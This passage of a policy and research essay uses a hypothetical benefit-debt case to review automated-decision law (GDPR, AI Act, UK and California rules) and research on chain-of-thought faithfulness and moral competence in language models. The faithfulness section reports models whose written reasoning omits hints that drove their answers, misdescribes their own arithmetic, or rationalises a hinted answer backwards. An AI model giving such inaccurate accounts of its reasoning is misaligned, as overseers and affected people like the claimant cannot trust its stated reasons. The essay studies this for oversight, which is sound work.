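Suppose first that Mrs Lowe's council were in an EU country with the same benefit rules. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22(2) allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, where EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or where the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

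The article does not define human intervention. In 2018 guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities say it should be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one body compute the score and another act on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor SCHUFA score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to TLT's *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, it mattered that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Under the opposite ruling, according to Matheson's *CJEU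 delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, the agency would have owed the applicant no explanation, and the lender generally could not have given one. The court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the individual never invokes it, as Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) notes.

An officer who approves whatever the score recommends would therefore give the council little protection. SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, but its reasoning should also apply where a council's staff almost always follow the council's own score.

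The second ruling, the CJEU's *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), concerns what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data, and the CJEU's press release adds that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* explains that this does not require disclosing the algorithm, and that a court or authority can examine trade secrets in private.

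The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which amounts to a counterfactual test. For the invented score, the council could tell Mrs Lowe that the program would have dropped her debt if her savings had been below about £420. It would also have dropped the debt if she had owed £2,600 instead of £1,800, because the formula treats larger debts as harder to collect in full. She could use those facts to argue that the program estimates whether she will pay, when the council is supposed to decide whether she should have to.

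The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian workers in Brussels, describes the plan as a move away from the article's general ban, and EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, also criticises it. According to the law firm bpv Grigorescu, part of the proposal clarifies when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. That part would not affect Mrs Lowe, because her debt does not arise from a contract.

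### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their risk. Annex III lists as high-risk public authorities' use of AI to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, as in the recovery of Mrs Lowe's £1,800. The invented formula might be too simple to meet the Act's definition of AI, but the Act would probably cover a more complex score or a language model that recommends a decision.

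Article 14 deals with human oversight. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current text, shows that the reviewer must be in a position to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
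- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

To interpret 0.69 correctly, Mrs Lowe's officer has to know that it is an estimate of repayment, not a measure of what Mrs Lowe deserves, but does not have to know how a model arrived at a particular sentence. Article 14 also mainly governs how developers design and supply systems. People must be able to oversee a system effectively, but the article does not require somebody to review every case. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

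According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, the article lets somebody affected by a decision ask the organisation that used the system, not its developer, to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that a person makes on the basis of an AI output, so the council could not avoid explaining its decision by having an officer sign the letter.

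Most of these duties do not apply yet. Under the European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, the requirements for Annex III systems, including Articles 14 and 26, apply from 2 December 2027, and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems already in use into line. Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the regulation postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can demand under Article 86 until those rules apply. The regulation also weakened the Act's training duty: organisations must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not ensure that it reaches any particular level. They also have little official technical guidance to consult. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk AI had appeared, and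 it concerned quality management.

### The UK and California

The real Mrs Lowe lives under British law. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which includes scores like hers. The Act does not list what a reviewer must know or do, though Article 22D lets ministers specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

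The UK has largely replaced the ban with safeguards. Under Article 22C, the council could let the program make a significant decision alone if the council told Mrs Lowe about the decision and let her comment on it, get a human to intervene and contest it. Article 22B is stricter about sensitive data such as health information. If her request mentioned that she had been treated for depression since the funeral, and a language model used this information in deciding, the council would need her explicit consent or a legal basis that also met a test of substantial public interest.

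California's rules are the most specific about the reviewer. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. A human counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must notify people before using the technology and explain on request how the technology processed their information and how the business used the output. It must usually also let people opt out, though in many cases it can instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer who meets similar conditions.

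These rules apply to businesses, not public bodies, so they would not help someone in Mrs Lowe's position against a Californian county. They would cover a large letting company that used a score to refuse her a flat.

| Rule | If the score alone decides | If an officer signs the decision | What Mrs Lowe could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Prohibited unless national law authorises it with safeguards | Still prohibited in principle if the officer draws strongly on the score | How the program used her data, if the decision counts as automated |
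| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | Allowed, if people can oversee the system effectively | The same duties apply | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Allowed with safeguards, and stricter limits for sensitive data | Outside these rules if the officer's involvement is meaningful | Information about the decision and human intervention, if it counts as automated |
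| California | Not covered, because the council is a public body | Not covered | Nothing under these rules |

Except under the AI Act, a council or business can escape most of these duties by adding a human reviewer. This gives it a reason to add one cheaply, which is how moral crumple zones arise. Whether such a reviewer is enough depends on how strictly courts and regulators interpret phrases such as "meaningful human involvement". California's test is the hardest to satisfy with a signature, because a reviewer who looked only at the score would fail it.

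The language model's letter raises a further problem. The council can work out exactly what would have changed the invented score, because the formula has five terms. If a model recommended the refusal, an explanation of the principles "actually applied" would have to identify which facts in the file led to that recommendation. The officer could copy out the model's stated reasons, but this would meet the standard only if those reasons described what produced the recommendation.

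## Whether the written reasoning shows what produced the answer

The council would like to treat a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written working), or the reasons in its letter to Mrs Lowe, as an explanation of why the model recommended a refusal. Researchers have tested how far people can rely on such explanations, mostly using quiz questions and mathematics, by changing something the model reads or writes and checking whether its answer changes.

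### Four conditions

Suppose a model writes this reasoning before it drafts the letter: "Mrs Lowe had a duty to report the death. Her savings exceed the debt, so repaying it would cause no hardship. The bereavement does not excuse 30 weeks of silence. The council should therefore recover the money." *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that such a text must meet to count as a faithful explanation.

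Written reasoning is causally relevant if each step affects the model's answer. If somebody changed the savings step to "she has no savings" and the model refused just as often, that step would be irrelevant, even if it looked sensible.

Causal dependence means the answer comes from the written reasoning rather than from something else. For example, a manager may have left a note on the file that reads "recover". If the model refuses because of the note and then gives the duty, the savings and the silence as its reasons, the written reasoning is a rationalisation.

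Written reasoning is complete if it includes every important cause of the answer. It doesn't have to describe every calculation inside the model, but it must mention the note or Mrs Lowe's surname if either affected the answer.

Reasoning is sound if its steps meet the relevant standards of logic, arithmetic or law. The savings step is unsound because the hardship test is about income, so savings larger than the debt do not rule out hardship.

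Barez and colleagues call the four conditions jointly necessary, but also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. It seems right not to require it, because soundness concerns whether the reasoning justifies the answer, while the other three conditions concern what caused the answer. If a model refuses because it has confused savings with income, and its written reasoning shows the confusion, the council still has an accurate account of why the model made a bad decision.

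People often don't check whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it shows what produced the answer. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and found that 217 based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning was faithful. Three of the 13 papers on law and finance did so.

### Planted hints

Researchers most often test whether written reasoning is complete by adding a known influence to the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model's answer changes from, say, B to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025 tests by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning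 mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's about 39%.

These rates depend heavily on the hints and on how researchers count. In tests by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no comparable training in reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-27B, and rated 69.7% of the working faithful overall, but only 35.5% for one of its five kinds of hint. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with people, the rate was 97.3% by keyword search but 53.9% when a Claude Sonnet model read the same kind of working. A keyword search can match the professor's name even where the working doesn't present the professor's opinion as a reason.

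Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, that silence about a hint may be mere incompleteness. Any short text leaves out most of what happened inside the model, and what remains may still be accurate. They therefore tested whether working that never mentions a hint can still carry its influence. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, let c and c_h be the working the model writes for each, and let p be the probability of the hinted answer. The two effects are:

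- direct effect: p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)
- indirect effect, through the working: p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

In an example with invented numbers, the hint is the manager's note. With the original working and no note, the probability of a refusal is 0.30. Adding the note while keeping the original working raises it to 0.50, a direct effect of 0.20. Without the note, but with the working the model wrote after reading it, the probability is 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.15. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions.

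So the working had some effect on the answer. But this would help Mrs Lowe little, because her officer would read reasons that the note had tilted towards recovery and see no sign of the note in them. The working would partly meet the condition of causal dependence but fail the condition of completeness.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many answers to each question. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Google's Gemma 3 4B mentioned it in at least one of 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time. The other two small models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped with less conspicuous hints. This suggests that Gemma could put the hint into words but often left it out. The council sends only one letter, however, so what matters there is how often a single attempt mentions the hint. A model that did so in only 13% of its attempts would still have an 89% chance (1 − 0.87^16) of mentioning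 it at least once in 16.

Their evidence also has a technical weakness. The model they used to detect mentions of a hint was correct in only 36% of the cases it flagged, and it found only 31% of the actual mentions. Two of their other tests gave the same results when they kept only written reasoning that contained none of the hint's words.

### A sum done one way and described another

Hint tests infer a cause from outside the model, but Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They used the method that had found the intermediate step "Texas" between "Dallas" and "Austin". According to Barez and colleagues, the model combined features that do arithmetic with others that work like a lookup table, including one that amounts to "add something near 36 to something near 60". But when Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had reached the answer,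 it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, as taught in school.

Carrying does give 95, so nobody reading the explanation could have found a fault in it. Barez and colleagues class the mismatch as a failure of completeness that only a look inside the model can reveal. It probably arises because a model learns to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, but learns to add by whatever method predicts the right digits. Nothing in that training makes the description match the method. People make similar mistakes, as Nisbett and Wilson found, but the mismatch still means that a fluent and correct explanation is not evidence of the method the model used.

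In another traced example, the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote several steps that ended in 4, but internally it had worked backwards. It divided the hinted answer by 5 to get an intermediate value of 0.8, then presented 0.8 as the result of a calculation. The refusal raises the same concern, because a model that starts from "recover" can find steps that lead there.

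Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for the same kind of gap in five open models with up to 9 billion parameters. They found internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it wrote out its working first. Removing these shared features lowered the probability of the answer, while removing other features chosen at random barely changed it. Some of the features that affected the answer never appeared in the written working.

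### Steps that change nothing

In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), Kambhampati's group tested its doubts about intermediate text by training small models from scratch to find routes through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. The training examples included the working of A*, a standard search procedure. A* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest g + h, where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance left to the goal if there were no walls. The working records each cell as A* explores it, so every line has an exact meaning that a program can check.

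Models trained on mazes with correct working often produced a correct route after invalid working. The researchers then trained models on mazes paired with the working for a different maze. These models did about as well as the first ones, and better on unfamiliar types of maze. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes made correct routes more common but did not make the working more valid.

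These models had half a billion parameters and had never seen ordinary language, so the result does not directly apply to a model that drafts council letters. It does show that writing out steps can improve a model's answers even when the steps don't mean what a reader takes them to mean.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each reasoning step affects the final answer in much larger models. They slightly altered a number in one step, so that "30 × 60 = 1,800" might become "30 × 60 = 1,803", and recorded the change in the probability of the model's final answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps also altered, because a step may be unnecessary when the others are correct but sufficient when they are not. A step's score is the average size of the two changes. If the probability falls from 0.97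 to 0.96 with the earlier steps intact and from 0.40 to 0.10 with them altered, the score is (0.01 + 0.30)/2, or 0.155.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On a standard set of competition mathematics problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely intact. Useful and decorative steps were mixed together, and in some decorative steps the model appeared to check its own work.

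Part of the explanation is that a model can settle on its answer before it finishes writing out its reasoning. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of the final answer through the written reasoning of several reasoning models. It often jumped to a high level in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and stayed there. Stopping at the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

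To test whether a reader can pick out the steps that mattered, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted small Qwen3 models 50 times from each point in their working and counted how often they reached the same final answer. They measured a step's importance by how much it changed the share of restarts that did so. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have set up the problem wrongly, which made no difference. It later wrote that it might have misplaced a particular point, then found a sign error, and its chance of reaching its final answer rose from 52% to 94%.

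Steps with a clear effect were rare, about 2% of the total in one test set. Four language models were asked to find them by reading, and the best scored about a ninth of the highest score possible given the noise in the measurements. Du and colleagues then trained models specifically for the task and examined the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest. Among those steps, 55 to 60% had actually mattered when the original answer was wrong, compared with only 8 to 16% when it was right.

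Du and colleagues explain that this measure can miss a necessary step. If a model would write the step on every attempt, the step changes no probabilities and scores zero. "Mrs Lowe had a duty to report the death" might appear in every run and score zero, even if every refusal depended on it. A low score therefore shows that the step added no new information about what the model would answer, but doesn't show that the model ignored it.

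One of their experiments comes closer to the council's kind of question. They gave a small reasoning model, Qwen3-1.7B, 100 accounts of personal disputes in which readers strongly agreed that the writer was in the wrong. Without a hint, the model sided with the writer 37% of the time, and 58% of its answers contained at least one step that mattered. When the prompt suggested that the writer was not in the wrong, the model sided with the writer 95% of the time and only 15% of its answers contained such a step, so the hint had mostly determined the verdict before the reasoning began.

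### Working that a model needs

Most of these results come from questions that a model might answer without writing out any working. Some researchers argue that on harder tasks the written working is part of the computation, because the model cannot hold the whole solution internally and has to build on what it has already written. Barez and colleagues take this argument seriously and conclude that researchers should measure faithfulness task by task.

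Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this by planting errors. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its working, deleted everything after it, and made the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the changed step had not controlled the result. The table shows how often the models followed the error to a wrong answer.

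| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Harder reasoning problems | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it relied more on its written reasoning as the questions got harder. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and relied more on its written reasoning. The DeepSeek model, which had learned from a reasoning model, rarely followed the errors, and its reliance did not rise steadily with difficulty.

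The figure for the hardest questions is probably too high. Two people checked a random sample and put Gemma's rate on that set at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They found 15% for the exam questions and 0% for school arithmetic, so the order is the same but the gap is smaller. A cleaner comparison uses only altered numbers. Gemma followed these in 3.9% of cases in school arithmetic and 64.5% in long calculations, where whole-number answers make scoring mistakes less likely.

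Jia and Mu claim only that the written reasoning affects the answer. A model could depend on its written steps and still leave out whatever led it to write them, as in the example of the manager's note. The three models they tested were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

It is hard to say where a waiver falls on this scale, because Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often a model gets the right answer, and there is no agreed right answer for Mrs Lowe. The hardship arithmetic may need written working, at least in a small model. The decision itself needs none, in the sense that a model can go straight to "not" or "to" after reading the file. I would guess that the working matters for the £11.25 test and much less for the choice that follows it.

 

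### Predicting the model instead of reading it

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with a slightly different input. If the letter says that savings determined the recommendation, a reader should be better able to predict what the model would recommend for a widow with no savings.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, a system that produces such tests in large numbers. CHIVE runs a model 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations, and a second model looks for odd behaviour in the answers. The second model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, reruns the first model on each version, and counts how often the behaviour recurs. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2.

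In one conversation, a user asked for an explanation of an animation program containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that returns a whole number from 2 to 11 when given 10 and 2. Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 runs. When CHIVE renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", which leaves the calculation unchanged, the error appeared in 1 of 30. Removing the rest of the program made almost no difference, so the error came from the parameter names. The model usually traced the arithmetic correctly, step by step, and then stated a range that contradicted it.

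Another case resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study. Qwen3-8B had to choose two television shows from a list of 14, and always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity, but when CHIVE moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested whether tools that read a model's internal state help predict the results of these edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read each conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour, with or without one of three tools. One answers questions about the internal state, one describes it in words, and one lists its active features. None improved the predictions, and replacing Opus with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did not help. The tools' output often included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the written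 descriptions causally linked the two for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

The tools in the experiment could only read the model's internal state. They could not suppress a feature and rerun the model, as in the Dallas experiment, because that would have been too close to running the edit itself. The result therefore counts against the hope that an officer could use a description of a model's internal state to learn why it refused, but not against suppressing features and rerunning the model.

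Qwen3-8B and a much larger Qwen model gave explanations of their own behaviour that did not help any of five models predict it. After the Qwen models were trained on CHIVE's findings, their explanations helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported a more favourable result. Karvonen and colleagues think this may be because it used a simpler task, explaining classifications based on tables of facts.

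### Deleting the bereavement

The council can run this kind of test without access to the model's internals. To find out whether the bereavement affected the recommendation, it would first fix the model version, instructions and settings, then run the original file 30 times, each in a new session, and count the refusals. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that the same model can give different answers, and different explanations, for identical input, so one run is not enough. If the model refuses in 17 of 30 runs, two runs of the same file will give different recommendations about half the time.

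Next, the council deletes every mention of her husband's death, which may appear in her request, the data check and the household record, and runs the file another 30 times. Deletion alone leaves his absence from January unexplained, and the model might react to that gap. A second version should therefore say that he moved out in January, which keeps the date and the household size the same. A third should change something that ought not to matter, such as the wording of a sentence about payment dates, to show how much the count changes after even an irrelevant edit.

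The council should count recommendations and ignore how sympathetic the letters sound. The table gives three invented results and the range of true changes compatible with each, using the usual 95% margin of error.

| Refusals, original file | Refusals, bereavement deleted | Change in refusal rate | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | Up 13 to 54 points | The bereavement counted in her favour |
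| 17 of 30 | 18 of 30 | Down 22 to up 28 points | No detectable effect |
| 17 of 30 | 6 of 30 | Down 14 to 59 points | The bereavement counted against her |

The middle result would give no support to a sentence in the letter saying that her loss was carefully considered. But it would not prove that the loss played no part, because 30 runs can miss a moderate effect. Reliably detecting a ten-point change would take several hundred runs of each version. Even with the loss deleted, the file may produce the same waivers if it still says that a registrar told her the council would be informed, so the council should also test a version with both facts deleted.

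More edits would be needed before anyone could conclude from the last result that the model penalises widows. If the model also refused about 17 times in the version where the husband moved out, it would be reacting to an unreported change in the household, whatever the cause. If it refused about 6 times, the death itself would be the likely reason.

These counts describe how the model tends to treat the file, but they cannot establish what produced a particular letter. They would still give Mrs Lowe grounds for a question that the model's stated reasons do not. If the council told her that the model recommended refusal in 17 of 30 runs, she could ask why the officer signed one of those 17 and not one of the other 13.

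## Whether models' moral verdicts respond to the considerations people use

The council could use reruns like these to find out whether one fact affects one recommendation. Researchers have looked at a wider range of cases to see whether models' moral answers depend on the same things as people's. In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and several universities, published a roadmap for this research in Nature. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. This distinction applies the basing relation to ethics. If Mrs Lowe ought to get a waiver, a model that recommends one has performed well, but it is competent only if her hardship and the reasons for her silence led to the recommendation.

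Language models have performed well on moral tasks for some time. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) found that people rated GPT-4's moral explanations higher than those written by other people, though they could often tell which were GPT-4's.

Competence is harder to test, for three reasons described in UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Haas's co-author Joshua May teaches philosophy. One is the problem of imitation. Models have read the standard moral puzzles and the commentary on them, so a good answer may come from memory. Haas and colleagues want new cases that a model cannot answer by guessing what people would like to hear. One of their cases involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

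Another problem is that many considerations can matter in a moral case, and which ones do depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if it keeps a party a surprise, while the day of the week makes no difference. A good test would vary both relevant and irrelevant details and check that the model's verdict changes only in response to the relevant ones.

Communities may also disagree about what morality requires, such as whether a widow's children should help pay her debts. Agreement with any one group is therefore a poor measure of moral competence, and Haas and colleagues suggest an international effort to write tests for different cultures. May doubts that current models have moral competence but thinks future ones might.

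### The same verdict with different motives

Most tests check whether models' verdicts match human ones. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise this focus in *Beyond Verdicts*, and a study of whistleblowing illustrates what such tests can miss.

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story in which a hospital doctor, Dr Schmitt, bills a health insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either stays silent or tells the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper. Each participant read one version and rated Dr Bauer from 1 to 6 on 16 character traits and 12 possible motives. The motives fell into four groups: duty, wanting to help, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague.

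The human ratings came from two earlier samples. One had 125 people, recruited through a university mailing list and a psychology magazine's website, who read the story as something that had just happened in their own team. The other had 742 members of an online panel, who read it as something they had heard about later. Wu and Dreher gave the same materials to five models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. They collected 200 responses from each model for each combination of story version and sample wording, each time telling the model to answer as a person of a given age and gender.

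The models' average character ratings for the four versions correlated with the first sample's at 0.90 to 0.95, and with the second's at 0.75 to 0.94. But a high correlation over four averages is easy to get, because correlation ignores how high the ratings are and how far apart. If a model's average were always 2 plus half the human average, the correlation would be 1, even though the model would give a 3 where people gave a 2. Llama's correlation with the first sample was 0.92, yet it rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

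The motives differed much more. The table shows how the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud instead of staying silent, compared with the first human sample.

| Who rated | Wanting to help | Hostility | Self-interest | Duty | Character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.01 | +0.66 | −0.80 | +2.55 | +1.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | −3.07 | +3.93 | +2.61 |
| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | −0.73 | +3.62 | +2.27 |
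| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | −2.76 | +4.95 | +2.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | −1.06 | +1.74 | +1.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | −0.31 | +0.62 | +0.62 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud, but they did not think the doctor was more eager to help, and they suspected more hostility. The models also rated reporting as admirable, but every model rated the doctor as more eager to help, which is a more favourable account of the motive. Rescaling the models' ratings would not remove this difference, because a positive rescaling cannot turn a clear increase into no change.

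People also marked Dr Bauer down for hostility. With the other motives held constant, each extra point of perceived hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower. This link was weaker in four of the five models, and close to zero in some. The human effect is also small, since five extra points of hostility would lower the character rating by only about 0.7 points.

These results don't show what caused anyone's verdict. People and models rated motives and character in the same sitting, so a person might have decided that Dr Bauer was admirable and then filled in motives to match. The story never states Dr Bauer's motives, so the models' ratings were not wrong just because they differed from people's. The models' ratings also bunched at the top of the scale, which can weaken a statistical link between two ratings. The analyses were not planned in advance, they concern a single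 story, and the five models date from 2024 and 2025. Wu and Dreher say that their results concern patterns in the answers, not the mechanism behind them.

If a model and a person reach the same verdict, that is only weak evidence that they weighed the same considerations. This matters for Mrs Lowe because her officer has to judge whether she kept quiet for the money or because she thought the registrar had told the council. A model that assumes the best of her and an officer who looks at the evidence may both recommend a waiver, but for different reasons. The whistleblowing study cannot show that models are kinder to benefit claimants, but a council could check by asking officers and a model to rate claimants' motives in the same files.

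### Listing what matters

A more direct approach is to ask models which considerations bear on a case. *MoReBench* (2025), by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, is a collection of moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, professional philosophers wrote a list of 10 to 30 points that a good analysis should cover, weighted by importance. A model writes an analysis of the dilemma, and a second model checks which points the analysis contains. Leading models scored about 60 to 75%, which suggested that they were overlooking much of what matters.

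Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, reply that the comparison was unfair because the philosophers had to list everything relevant, while the models had to write an essay. A good essay leaves things out, so a point missing from a model's essay was not necessarily overlooked. They therefore gave the models the philosophers' task on 100 of the dilemmas and counted how many of the philosophers' points appeared in the models' lists.

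| Model | Points captured by its list | Points covered by its essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

This rebuts the claim that the leading models don't know what matters. But the lower half of the table makes it doubtful that the lists measure moral reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B is small enough to run on a phone, and its list still captured 81.2% of the philosophers' points. Llama 3.1 8B did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

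One explanation is that the considerations are common knowledge, which even a small model picks up from ordinary text. Another is that the lists contain points general enough to suit almost any dilemma, such as "identifies the people affected". Scoring each list against the philosophers' points for a different dilemma would help distinguish these explanations. If a list about a dying patient matched 70% of the points about a dishonest employee, most of the score would depend little on the case.

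Zhu and Lazar also counted the points unique to each side. For 11 larger models, 5,748 points appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the philosophers', a ratio of 2.26 to 1. Many of the models' extra points concern how to write an analysis, such as framing the dilemma fairly or connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. Excluding the category "practical wisdom or framing" lowers the ratio to about 1.6 to 1. The two sides were about even on consequences, harm and benefit, with 878 points unique to the models and 917 to the philosophers. The models' lists more often included deception, dignity and shame, while the philosophers' more often included effects on careers and institutions.

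Knowing the considerations is also the easier part of the officer's job. The Department for Work and Pensions' guide already lists illness, savings and other factors, and an answer that only copied that list would do fairly well on a test of this kind. The guide leaves the officer to weigh those factors. Zhu and Lazar believe that models can do this too, because the essays' average score rose from 70.9% to 89.3% after they had models reword the philosophers' points in more general terms. But with the new wording, Gemma 3 4B, another small model, scored 89.0%, against 89.9% for GPT-5.4. If the new wording makes nearly every essay pass, a pass is little evidence that a model weighed anything well. Zhu and Lazar say that their results don't settle whether models reach their verdicts for the right sort of reasons.

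The dilemmas also make the relevant facts more obvious than a council file does. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) object that most tests of moral competence use prepackaged scenarios that highlight the moral features, and seldom test whether a model recognises that it needs more information. A typical test scenario would state that Mrs Lowe's savings are for her husband's headstone, whereas the real file lists only "£2,000". A competent officer would see that the purpose of the money might matter and ask her about it.

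Studies of models' internal states provide some evidence that moral concepts affect their answers. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using five kinds of moral concern that psychologists distinguish: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find the internal direction for care, they averaged a model's internal state over scenarios about care and subtracted the average for other scenarios. When they added a multiple of that direction to the internal state as the model ran, its moral answers shifted in the expected way.

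These models contain something that works like a concept of care, and it can change what they write. That counts against the view that moral vocabulary is only a surface pattern. However, the experiment shows only that steering the concept changes the answers. It doesn't show how much the concept contributes without steering. Measuring that would require suppressing the concept, as Lindsey and colleagues did with "Texas".

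### Changes that should not matter

A moral verdict that rests on the relevant considerations should stay the same when anything else changes, but models' verdicts often don't. Haas and colleagues, quoted in UAB Reporter, mention research in which models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it asked for a short open reply or offered multiple choices. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' answers to moral dilemmas.

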